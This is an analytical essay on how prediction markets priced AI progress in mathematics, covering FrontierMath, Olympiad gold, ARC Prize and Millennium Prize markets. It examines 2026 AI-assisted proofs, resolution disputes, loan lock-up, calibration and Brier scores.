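Manifold's staff had to replace their main market on the best FrontierMath score of 2025 because AI had quickly exceeded its score ranges. They told traders on Manifold that opening with 20 ranges would have spread the liquidity too thinly. The replacement, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, relied for its result on AI Digest, which had asked forecasters the same question in a survey.

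The new market also had a cash-prize version, which Manifold resolved to percentages on 12 February 2025, when it was closing such markets. The mana prices below date from October 2025 or earlier, probably well after February.

| Best score in 2025 | Cash version, February 2025 | Mana version, by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35% to 40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40% to 45% | 12% | 9% |
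| 45% to 50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% to 65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65% or more | 38% | 5% |

The year-end figure was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The cash version had priced a result of at least 40% at 86%, and the mana version had priced it at 27%. The cash forecast was too high and the mana forecast too low, and neither put more than 12% on the winning range. The cash figures deserve less weight because only 14 people had traded, for a total of about $119.

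The survey did better, with a median forecast of 40%. The best score was 2% when people answered, or 24% if they answered after OpenAI announced o3. Traders in the mana market had months more information, but they may have seen a long stretch without a new record and concluded that the record wouldn't rise before the end of the year. If AI Digest counted the score that settled the 30% market in February, a price of 57% on "below 35%" meant that traders expected the record to rise by less than five points in the rest of the year.

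Eleven traders on a Manifold market bet on when any fully automated method would reach 85% on FrontierMath, with no limit on computing. At an unknown date, the market put 17% on "January 2027" and 49% on "January 2028". Models had reached 94% by September 2026, so the 17% answer was right, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd's October review of 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd had forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which AI had already passed by the end of 2025. Another Manifold market, *Will Al achieve 95% or higher score on the FrontierMath benchmark*, had a 2030 deadline and stood at 81% by February 2026. By September, AI was one point short of 95%, with more than three years left.

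### Superhuman mathematics, unless AGI comes first

Daniel Reeves set much stricter criteria in Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*. AI must be able to solve any problem that fits on a sheet of paper and can be solved by a team of winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It must also reach the top of FrontierMath and every other mathematics benchmark, and beat the best humans on cost and speed. It doesn't need to choose good research questions or be publicly available.

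The price was near 50% when Reeves decided that was too high and started betting. It had fallen to 18% by September 2025 and was 19% by October. Reeves's list of markets shows it at 26% in June 2026, with 107 traders.

The market resolves N/A if AGI comes first. Here AGI means AI that can do essentially all the work people do remotely, which is a different definition from the Turing test in "AGI When?". Because an N/A resolution reverses every trade, traders can ignore the cases in which it happens. Let $m$ be the probability that superhuman mathematics comes first, $g$ the probability that AGI comes first, and $r$ the probability that neither arrives by the deadline. The price should then be

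$$\frac{m}{m+r}$$

If $m$ is 15%, $g$ is 40% and $r$ is 45%, the price is 15/60, or 25%. But an AI that can do nearly every remote job can presumably do a mathematician's, so the chance of superhuman mathematics before 2030 by either route is about 55%. A trader could therefore price this market at 26% and still think superhuman mathematics by then is more likely than not.

The price can also stay the same while expectations change a lot. If AI in general speeds up, so that $m$ is 10%, $g$ is 60% and $r$ is 30%, the price is 10/40, which is 25% again, although the chance of superhuman mathematics by either route has risen to 70%. The condition protects NO buyers from the futures in which AI advances fastest, because they get their mana back if AGI arrives first. YES buyers also have to be right about which of the two arrives first.

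*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes the outcome YES buyers need. It argues that AI could be vastly better than people at mathematics for several years, in the late 2020s and early 2030s, while remaining worse than them at most office jobs. Anyone who finds this convincing should think $g$ is small and take the price almost at face value. But the market's deadline falls in the middle of that period, so the argument doesn't imply a high price.

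The trader nathanwei, whose comments show Ṁ8,000 in NO purchases, asked whether the market would resolve NO if AGI came first. Reeves's reply began with "Correct", but it may have been answering another question in the same comment, which was whether the market was conditional. Under the written rules, the market would resolve N/A. nathanwei thought four and a half years was far too little time, and gave language models "no chance" of acing the US olympiad within a year. Language models won gold at the international olympiad that July.

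Another trader asked whether proving a famous conjecture would be enough. Reeves said that if an AI solved a famous problem but still got stuck on things human mathematicians can do, the test would be whether people would call a human with the same abilities the greatest mathematician, or at least the greatest raw prodigy, of all time. nathanwei objected that an AI could fill 300 papers in a top journal with counterexamples and still not make human mathematicians obsolete, but Reeves replied that a YES resolution didn't require human mathematicians to be obsolete.

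This exchange matters more now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof gives YES holders a strong argument, but a talented mathematician guided the AI, and 94% on FrontierMath is not a perfect score. Reeves has a stake in the answer and has promised to let someone else make the final decision if necessary.

### Odds on a million-dollar problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Manifold users opened many markets on the other six, with different rules about human help and who had to accept the proof.

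| Question | Price of YES | Human help | Who must accept the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone solves one before 2030 | 47%, April 2025 | Allowed | Clay |
| AI solves one before 2030 | 50%, July 2025 | No mathematical ideas | A journal or Clay |
| AI solves one before 2032 | 39%, May 2025 | AI must be the main solver | A journal and mathematicians generally |
| AI solves one before 2035 | 50%, February 2026 | None while solving | Manifold resolves the market |

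Each price is from the date shown or earlier. The first and third rows come from the Manifold markets *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* and *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*. The rules in the second row come from Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*.

These prices were inconsistent, because they implied that AI was more likely to solve a problem by itself before 2030 than anyone was by any means, and more likely to do so before 2030 than before 2032. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave only a 31% chance to the years 2025 to 2029, at about the time the second market stood at 50%.

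Traders can in theory profit from such a mismatch. If the rules matched and both prices were available at once, someone could buy one YES share in the 2032 market for Ṁ0.39 and one NO share in the 2030 market for Ṁ0.50. At least one of the two would pay Ṁ1, whatever AI did, for a guaranteed gain of about 12%. But the mana could be locked up for more than six years, and the 2032 market had only 10 traders, so even a modest purchase would have moved the price. The rules also don't match exactly, so the gain isn't guaranteed.

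A sceptic estimated the chances on Manifold from history alone. The seven problems had been open for about 500 years in total and had produced one solution, or one per 500 problem-years. With six problems and seven years left,

$$6\times7\times\frac{1}{500}\approx 0.08$$

which the trader gave as 9%. This is a reasonable starting point if the rate of progress stays the same, but most people buying YES expected AI to change it. One of them thought that the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, might fall this decade.

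The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, had longer odds. By October 2025, the price of "no proof" in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had risen from 75% to 86%. The price of a human–AI collaboration had fallen from 20% to 8%, while an AI working without significant help stayed at 3%. The market had only 20 traders, who still thought a collaboration was the most likely way to get a proof, which turned out to be right.

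A larger market, Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, had 178 traders and stood at 1% near its deadline at the end of 2025. Its rules were unusually generous, since an AI that wrote out a human's proof would have counted, but someone still had to find one.

### Who solved it

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and turning it into computer-checkable Lean code took another 17.

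The source of the ideas behind this apparently independent AI solution is disputed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises the account of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They made heavy use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

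Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those drafts or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. Live Science reported that month that OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

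The answer could decide how Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium*, the market with the 2035 deadline, resolves. Its rules allow people to train the AI only on "publicly available knowledge" and prohibit any human assistance during the solution process. If the model learned something useful from Buckmaster's drafts, OpenAI's proof would break the first rule, even if nobody helped the agents while they were running. By OpenAI's account, the company supplied the problem and the computing power and the agents found the argument, which would make the proof the best candidate for a YES.

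The Riemann proof is a weaker candidate in markets that demand an AI working alone. Alpöge announced it on 20 November 2026, the same day that he and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement, which gives Claude most of the credit for the final stretch but says that Alpöge had set the direction by choosing which two ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that the AI of the time could not have produced the proof without Alpöge. Alpöge's account doesn't establish that, but it is enough to show that the proof would fail a rule against people adding mathematical insights.

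The same account fits the answer "Human-AI Collaboration" in the market on who would prove the hypothesis. It also points to NO in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, which was at 5% by December 2025 and 3% by April 2026. One commenter on that market had put the chance below 1 in 100,000. A mathematician at OpenAI's closest rival proved the hypothesis with that rival's model less than eight months after the 3% price.

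Clear divisions between human and AI work will probably become less common. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Waiting for recognition

A correct proof is not enough for markets that require a journal or the Clay Institute to accept it. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. A journal still needs something people can referee. If none publishes the proof before the collaboration market's deadline, the market's creator might have to choose "no proof" even though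 computers have checked every line.

The institute is deliberately slow to award its prizes. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), its rules require publication in a refereed journal or something similar, then a wait of at least two years, then broad acceptance among mathematicians. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

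In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also expected the path to rigorous human understanding to be "arduous", and defended its unhurried process. Traders could argue about whether such praise counts as recognition, but the institute treated understanding and acceptance as still to come.

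A journal would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2027 for the institute to award the prize before 2030. The first market in the table may allow more time. It resolves YES if a proof "recognized by" the institute is published by 1 January 2030, and that deadline could apply only to publication. A paper published in 2028 that the institute recognised in 2031 would then still count, though the creator would have to keep the market open.

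Real-money traders seem to have overlooked the two-year wait. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows a 13% chance of an award before 2028, on a page from June 2026. Under the rules, an award by then would require a journal to have published the winning solution by the end of 2025. The market also excludes "a counterexample or disproof", which could lead to a dispute over the Navier–Stokes result. The official problem accepts a proof that solutions break down as well as a proof that they stay smooth, but someone holding NO could call a breakdown a counterexample.

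The last datable Manifold prices in these markets predate the proofs, so the size of any jump in September or November is unknown. Forecasters elsewhere had barely begun to anticipate the Riemann proof. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a longstanding bound related to it. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and still about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

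After the proof, traders on the real-money exchange Kalshi turned to another of the seven problems, P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. Traders in the same market put the chance that someone would settle the problem and have the answer verified in the 37 days left before 2027 at 16%.

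## What the cases show about bias in the prices

Some of these prices look badly wrong in hindsight. Traders blamed mana tied up for years, buyers who read only the title, excitement over announcements, and doubts about the judge. Each of these should distort prices differently, so the cases can be used as a rough check on all four explanations. In the table, a dash means that no record of a price or dispute survives, or that the market is still open and hasn't reached that stage.

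| Question | Judge | About a year before the end | Last price before the decisive news | Outcome | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky | 69% | 45% | YES | Do attempts late in 2025 count? |
| Gold at the 2025 contest, students' time limit | jack | 77% (January 2025) | 38% | Scores fit YES | Retries and later tuning |
| Same contest, AI already open to outsiders | Lovre | – | – | NO | Hints in the prompts |
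| Same contest, AI already published | RichBran | – | 12% | Probably NO | Is an old model with new scaffolding still old? |
| Perfect Olympiad score in 2026 | Creator | 60–70% | 62% | Scores fit YES | – |
| The same, open-weight model | Creator | 46% | 43% | Unclear | Who awards the points? |
| ARC Grand Prize by end of 2025 | Pfau | 49% | 7% | Almost certainly NO | Old puzzles or new? |
| ARC Grand Prize before 2027 | Creator | 35% | 45% | Should be YES | Is the top-score award enough? |
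| 85% on public ARC puzzles by start of 2025 | Greenblatt | – | – | NO | Cost limit |
| ARC contest winner scores 50% in 2025 | Bayesian | – | 16% | NO | Do commercial models count? |
| Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test by end of 2029 | Reeves | – | – | Open, 54% | Will anyone run it? |
| "AGI When?" | Unclear | – | – | Open, 2036 or 2038 | Does "capable of passing" need a test? |
| "Confusing" geometry in 2024 | Reeves | – | 5% (final) | Almost certainly NO | – |
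| o3 makes egregious errors | Reeves | – | 99% (final) | Almost certainly YES | – |
| AI beats technical people at maths | Reeves | – | – | Open, 29% | Who found the digit proof? |
| Image model wins Alexander's bet in 2023 | Edwin Chen | – | 62% | NO | One picture of a fox |
| Full AI film in early 2028 | Alexander | – | – | Open, 32% | "Pretty good", human help |
| Best FrontierMath score of 2025 is 40% or more | AI Digest | 86% (cash version) | 27% | 40.7%, so YES | – |
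| AI alone solves a Millennium problem before 2035 | Manifold | – | 50% | Unsettled | Did the model learn from private drafts? |
| Human–AI team proves Riemann by 2028 | Creator | – | 8% | Proved, not yet in a journal | Is checked code enough? |
| Superhuman maths before 2030 | Reeves | – | – | Open, 26% | What happens if AGI comes first? |

### Lock-up and loans

In February 2022, someone who agreed with Christiano that Olympiad gold had an 8% chance could buy NO in Chen's market at about Ṁ0.60 a share. Each share would pay Ṁ1 with 92% probability, so the expected return was

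$$\frac{0.92}{0.60}-1\approx 0.53$$

That sounds generous, but over nearly four years it comes to about 12% a year. A trader who could find one bet a month with an expected gain of 1% would do just as well and would get the mana back each time. When the price of YES was 58%, NO offered about 22% a year. A trader who wanted 25% would have left even that price alone, although it was seven times their own estimate. (The market opened under the old parimutuel system, so the real payout could have changed.)

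Lock-up discourages buyers on both sides, so it doesn't favour YES in general. According to *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, it leaves prices below 50% too high and prices above 50% too low. Traders who would correct the price of an unlikely outcome have to pay a lot for each NO share and wait years for a small gain.

As a remedy, the article describes a scheme in which Manifold lent traders 1% of whatever remained locked up in their stakes each day, without interest, and took the total back when the market resolved. A trader would have half the stake back after 69 days and 97% after a year. Over the life of the Olympiad market, a Ṁ60 stake would have tied up only as much mana as Ṁ60 locked up in full for 100 days.

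Loans help much more on long bets than on short ones. The article concludes that they help only a little, but its example is a one-week coin flip with a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of waiting. For that trader, waiting reduces the value of a Ṁ100 bet by Ṁ6.8 without loans and Ṁ6.6 with them. For a trader who wants a 12% annual return, waiting nearly four years reduces the value of a fair Ṁ100 bet by about Ṁ36 without loans and only about Ṁ3 with them.

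Manifold had no such loans when the Olympiad market opened, and has changed the scheme several times since. The trader who placed the Ṁ10,000 order for YES at 70% explained on Manifold, "Loans are back, baby." AdamK, who wanted an early resolution, wrote in the same thread that a delay would cost little with loans.

Manifold's rules became less favorable to long-term bets in January 2026. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced loans at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year if the interest compounds. A trader who had borrowed on those terms to buy NO in 2022 would have expected to pay nearly all of the 12% return in interest. Manifold also briefly paid 5% a year on open positions, but stopped because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

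Manifold still offers free loans. According to its FAQ, they pay out 1% to 3% of a position's value a day, but loans on any one market can't exceed 5% of a trader's equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe). A trader's total loans can't exceed their equity either, unless they have a higher-tier subscription. One trader at the limit complained on Manifold that they could see a return of over 5% on a three-year market but had no mana to buy it. Another pointed out that a cap on total loans pushes people towards markets that pay out sooner.

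Lock-up plausibly explains the Olympiad prices of early 2022. It can't explain the 45% price in July 2025, when anyone who bought YES stood to more than double their mana within months. Distant markets also don't always stay near 50%, since the film market fell to 26% with almost two years to go.

### Titles and rules

Some traders admitted betting on titles, including one who sold Ṁ477 of YES after o3's cheaper run fell short on the public ARC puzzles. Scott Alexander reports in his January 2026 *Mantic Monday* column that the slang for such people on the real-money exchanges is "rulescuck", meaning someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality.

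The same mistake is harder to find in the prices. Late in 2025, traders put Greenblatt's question about scoring 85% on the old ARC puzzles at 82% and Pfau's question at about 7%. If they had traded on the headline achievement alone, those prices would have been much closer. The price in one ARC contest market didn't move when Grok 4 did well. RichBran's Olympiad market was at 12% in the same week that Chen's was at 45%. In each case, enough traders had read the rules to keep the price in line with them, even in markets with few participants.

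There are two possible exceptions. One is the reported 30% price for Olympiad gold on "money markets" in spring 2025. If that was Polymarket's price, it was high for winning one of two named prizes, perhaps because traders relied on the title. The other is the market on the ARC Grand Prize before 2027, which traders still priced at 45% after ARC Prize had promised the award to the top score. Traders who ignore the detailed rules can therefore set a price too low as well as too high.

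### Announcements and the Brier score

Traders in the Olympiad and film markets seem to have overreacted to AI news. The Olympiad price rose from perhaps 20% to 69% when DeepMind announced its silver-medal score, reached 85% after o3, and then fell to 45%. The film price rose by about ten points on the news of Sora and had lost the whole gain by April 2026.

The price of an event happening by a deadline should usually fall as the deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened. Suppose the ARC Grand Prize had a 49% chance of being won within a year, with the same chance of a win each month until someone won. After six months without a winner, the chance would be 29%, and after nine months, 15%. Pfau's market fell from 49% to 29%, then 21%, then about 10%, so its decline isn't evidence that the starting price was too high.

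This doesn't excuse the Olympiad market, because the contest had a fixed date and the months before it gave an AI no chance to win. For that market, the Brier score gives a simple measure of error. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Since the market resolved YES, its scores were

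$$(1-0.69)^2\approx0.10,\qquad (1-0.82)^2\approx0.03,\qquad (1-0.45)^2\approx0.30$$

in July 2024, spring 2025 and July 2025. Traders did worse a few days before the contest than they had done a year earlier, and worse than someone who had said 50% throughout. jack's market followed the same course. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had it at 44% on 1 July, on its way from 77% to 38%, and its score went from 0.05 to 0.38.

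Whether the IMO gold result was a surprise depends on which month's price one uses. In the discussion under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a commenter wrote that it "was obviously going to happen". Another objected that the Manifold price had been about 40% just before, and the first replied that it had once been around 85%.

Even 45%, which scores 0.30, was a much better forecast than Yudkowsky's 16%, which scores 0.71, or Christiano's 8%, which scores 0.85. But a single event can't show whether a forecast was bad or unlucky. If the chance of gold really was 45%, a forecaster who knew that would still score 0.30 whenever gold happened.

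### The judge's share of the price

A market can resolve YES without the event that most traders have in mind, and the event can happen without a YES. Let $e$ be the probability of the event, $a$ the chance of a YES ruling if it happens, and $b$ the chance of a YES ruling if it doesn't. The price should be

$$ea+(1-e)b$$

The two Olympiad markets allow a rough estimate of $b$. Treat jack's price as the probability that an AI would win gold under strict rules, and assume that this would certainly settle Chen's market too. In the spring the prices were about 69% and 82%, so

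$$0.69+0.31\,b=0.82,\quad\text{which gives}\quad b\approx0.42$$

In July they were 38% and 45%, which gives a $b$ of about 0.11. Between those dates, Christiano explained in detail how he would rule. Traders seem to have first seen a good chance of YES by some looser route, such as an attempt in the autumn, and later very little chance. The size of the change is uncertain because the prices come from slightly different days and jack's market had its own judge.

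One trader had noticed the spring gap and asked Austin Chen about it on Manifold. The trader asked how the market would resolve if Christiano or Yudkowsky said in December that the leading labs had the capability, but that the systems those labs had shown might have trained on the problems. Under its literal wording, the market could have resolved YES or NO.

This kind of doubt seems to be common. Around August 2024, Pfau, who wrote two of the ARC markets, guessed that 66% of Manifold's AI questions and 33% of Metaculus's had an ambiguity big enough to move his probability by more than 10%. Most questions about benchmarks, for example, didn't say whether a model could search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. These are one experienced trader's impressions, but he had a direct interest, since two of his three largest positions depended heavily on details the creators hadn't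 specified.

Pfau also estimated that under 5% of Polymarket's questions were contentious, but a lack of dispute doesn't show that a question captured the milestone it was about. Polymarket's Olympiad question apparently settled at NO without trouble, even though two AI systems reached gold-medal scores that year. Professional rule-writers also fail to foresee some problems. Kalshi's rules for a market on the Oscars audience relied on the first figures from a major news source. The New York Times published higher figures the next day, but according to *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi kept to the first set.

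Distrust of the judge doesn't always affect the price. For example, Reeves's Turing test market was priced close to the smaller one that Manifold resolves itself.

### What insiders knew

The clearest case of insider trading in a Manifold market on AI came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety was about to publish a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies. A user who knew about it opened a market on whether such a statement would appear by the end of the month. Other traders pushed the price from 50% to 10% within hours. People who had seen the statement then bought YES, and a few of them agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could keep buying at a low price. The price was still only 59% on the morning of publication.

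Alexander argues in *Mantic Monday* that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants information, because it should only make prices more accurate. The 2023 market partly supports him. Insiders moved the price a long way in the right direction, but then held it near 50% even though they knew the statement was almost certain to appear.

In other cases, insider trading is only suspected. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Alexander describes a Polymarket trader who got 22 of 23 questions about Google's search rankings right and made $1 million. He thinks this person is almost certainly a Google insider, though nobody has a good way to identify them. That record is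 hard to attribute to luck. One correct bet on a release date is much weaker evidence of inside knowledge, since many people guess at release dates and some will be right.

No comparable evidence has emerged about the Olympiad, ARC or film markets. If anyone at OpenAI or Google traded on the 2025 Olympiad results before the announcements, they bought too little to matter, because the price was still around 40%.

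### Too slow on capability, too hopeful on prizes?

Several prices were too low for milestones that AI went on to reach. The last known prices before the news were 45% and 38% for gold in 2025, 27% for a FrontierMath score of at least 40%, and 62% for a perfect Olympiad score in 2026. A small market had only a 17% price on the date by which AI reached 85% on FrontierMath. Todd's review found that almost everyone had underestimated AI.

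One trader offered an explanation in the week of the Olympiad result. When models score 30% on a benchmark, the trader argued, people assume that 80% is years away because a person would need years to improve that much. But a score of 30% shows that the models can already do that kind of task, and more of the same training is usually enough to raise the score. The trader advised looking for benchmarks with scores above 10% and betting on faster progress than the price implied, and gave ARC-AGI-2 as the obvious example. The trader was right about the technology, since a commercial model with added software passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 within five months, but had already lost mana on it by buying YES in a market that counted only contest entries.

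Prices did not always lag behind AI progress. Traders put a 62% chance on an image model winning Alexander's bet in 2023, but Edwin Chen judged that none did. The cash version of the FrontierMath market put a 38% chance on a score of at least 65%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The Olympiad market was already at 85% in January 2025.

The evidence that traders were too optimistic about prizes comes mostly from one market. They gave the ARC Grand Prize a 49% chance of being won in 2025, and nobody won it. For 2026 they gave it 35%, then 45%, which was too pessimistic, because somebody won it. Shortly before the end of 2025, they had the contest markets about right, at 7% and 16%.

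### Manifold's record as a whole

If the famous AI markets leaned towards NO on capability, they differed from Manifold markets in general, which leaned towards YES. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) compared prices with outcomes in the site's resolved yes-or-no markets. Prices overstated the chance of YES by about 8 percentage points three days after opening, about 6 points at the midpoint, and about 1 point three days before resolution.

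Part of the early error probably comes from 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% of these markets resolved YES, but people's optimism about their own resolutions is weak evidence of how they price AI.

The study also gives results by topic. It uses a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the topic's overall share of YES:

| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill, early | Skill, midpoint | Skill, late |
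|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Competition maths | 359 | 44% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Traders did reasonably well on AI in general but poorly on mathematics, even shortly before markets closed, so the Olympiad market's late error was not unusual. The skill scores in the table measure the size of errors but not their direction, so they don't show whether traders in AI markets were too slow or too hopeful.

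A commenter pointed out that the study excluded markets with fewer than three traders or a life of under seven days, though nobody could have known either figure when the early prices were set. The author accepted the criticism and planned to correct the flaw, but found this harder than expected and decided to withdraw the post for the time being. The study also conflicts with an earlier check by a commenter in the 2024 discussion *Look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*, who found Manifold "basically perfectly calibrated" at the midpoint.

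Manifold reports a Brier score of 0.174 on its *Calibration* page. It calculates the score from a sample of past trades in markets with at least 15 traders, so busy markets count for more. Manifold warns that this method may understate accuracy, because other traders usually correct a large bad trade immediately.

Comparisons with Metaculus depend heavily on the questions used. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the sites on 64 questions that appeared on both and found scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold (lower is better). On a different set of 64 questions, all about AI, *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* gives Metaculus a score of 0.207. This is probably because the AI questions were harder, not because Metaculus forecasters had become much worse. A site's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well it does on AI questions.

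Nine markets in the first table have a reasonably clear outcome and a price from before it was known. The average Brier score of those prices is 0.23, which is worse than Manifold's overall score and barely better than predicting 50% every time. Heavy trading didn't prevent this. The 2026 study found that accuracy stopped improving beyond about Ṁ10,000 of trading, and the Olympiad market had 500 times that amount.

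### Famous markets as a sample

Nine markets are far too few to establish a bias. If the true chance of YES in each were near 50%, the share resolving YES would typically differ from that chance by about 17 percentage points through luck alone. Detecting a bias of 8 points, the size of the early bias in the 2026 study, would take about 150 independent markets. These nine aren't independent either, since three concern the same contest in July 2025.

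A bigger problem is that surprising results help make markets well known. People remember the Olympiad market because the price was 45% and the answer was YES. There would have been much less to discuss if the price had stayed at 82%. Disputes also attract attention, so a list of famous markets will contain more bad wording and awkward judges than an ordinary sample.

A few selected markets can be misleading evidence that traders underestimate AI. Traders put Olympiad gold at 45%, FrontierMath at 27%, a perfect score at 62% and the ARC prize at 45%, and all four happened. If those prices had been right and the events unrelated, the chance of that was only about 3%. But anyone free to choose from more than 4,000 resolved AI markets, only 32% of which resolved YES, could find four that suggest just as strongly that traders overestimate it.

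The cases help show how particular errors arise, but not how often. One trader admitted to skipping the cost limit, which shows that people do this, and the gap between Chen's price and jack's shows that the judge's rules can matter. To measure how often such things happen, someone would have to list every AI market open on a given day, record the prices, and wait for all of them to resolve, including the ones that nobody argued about.
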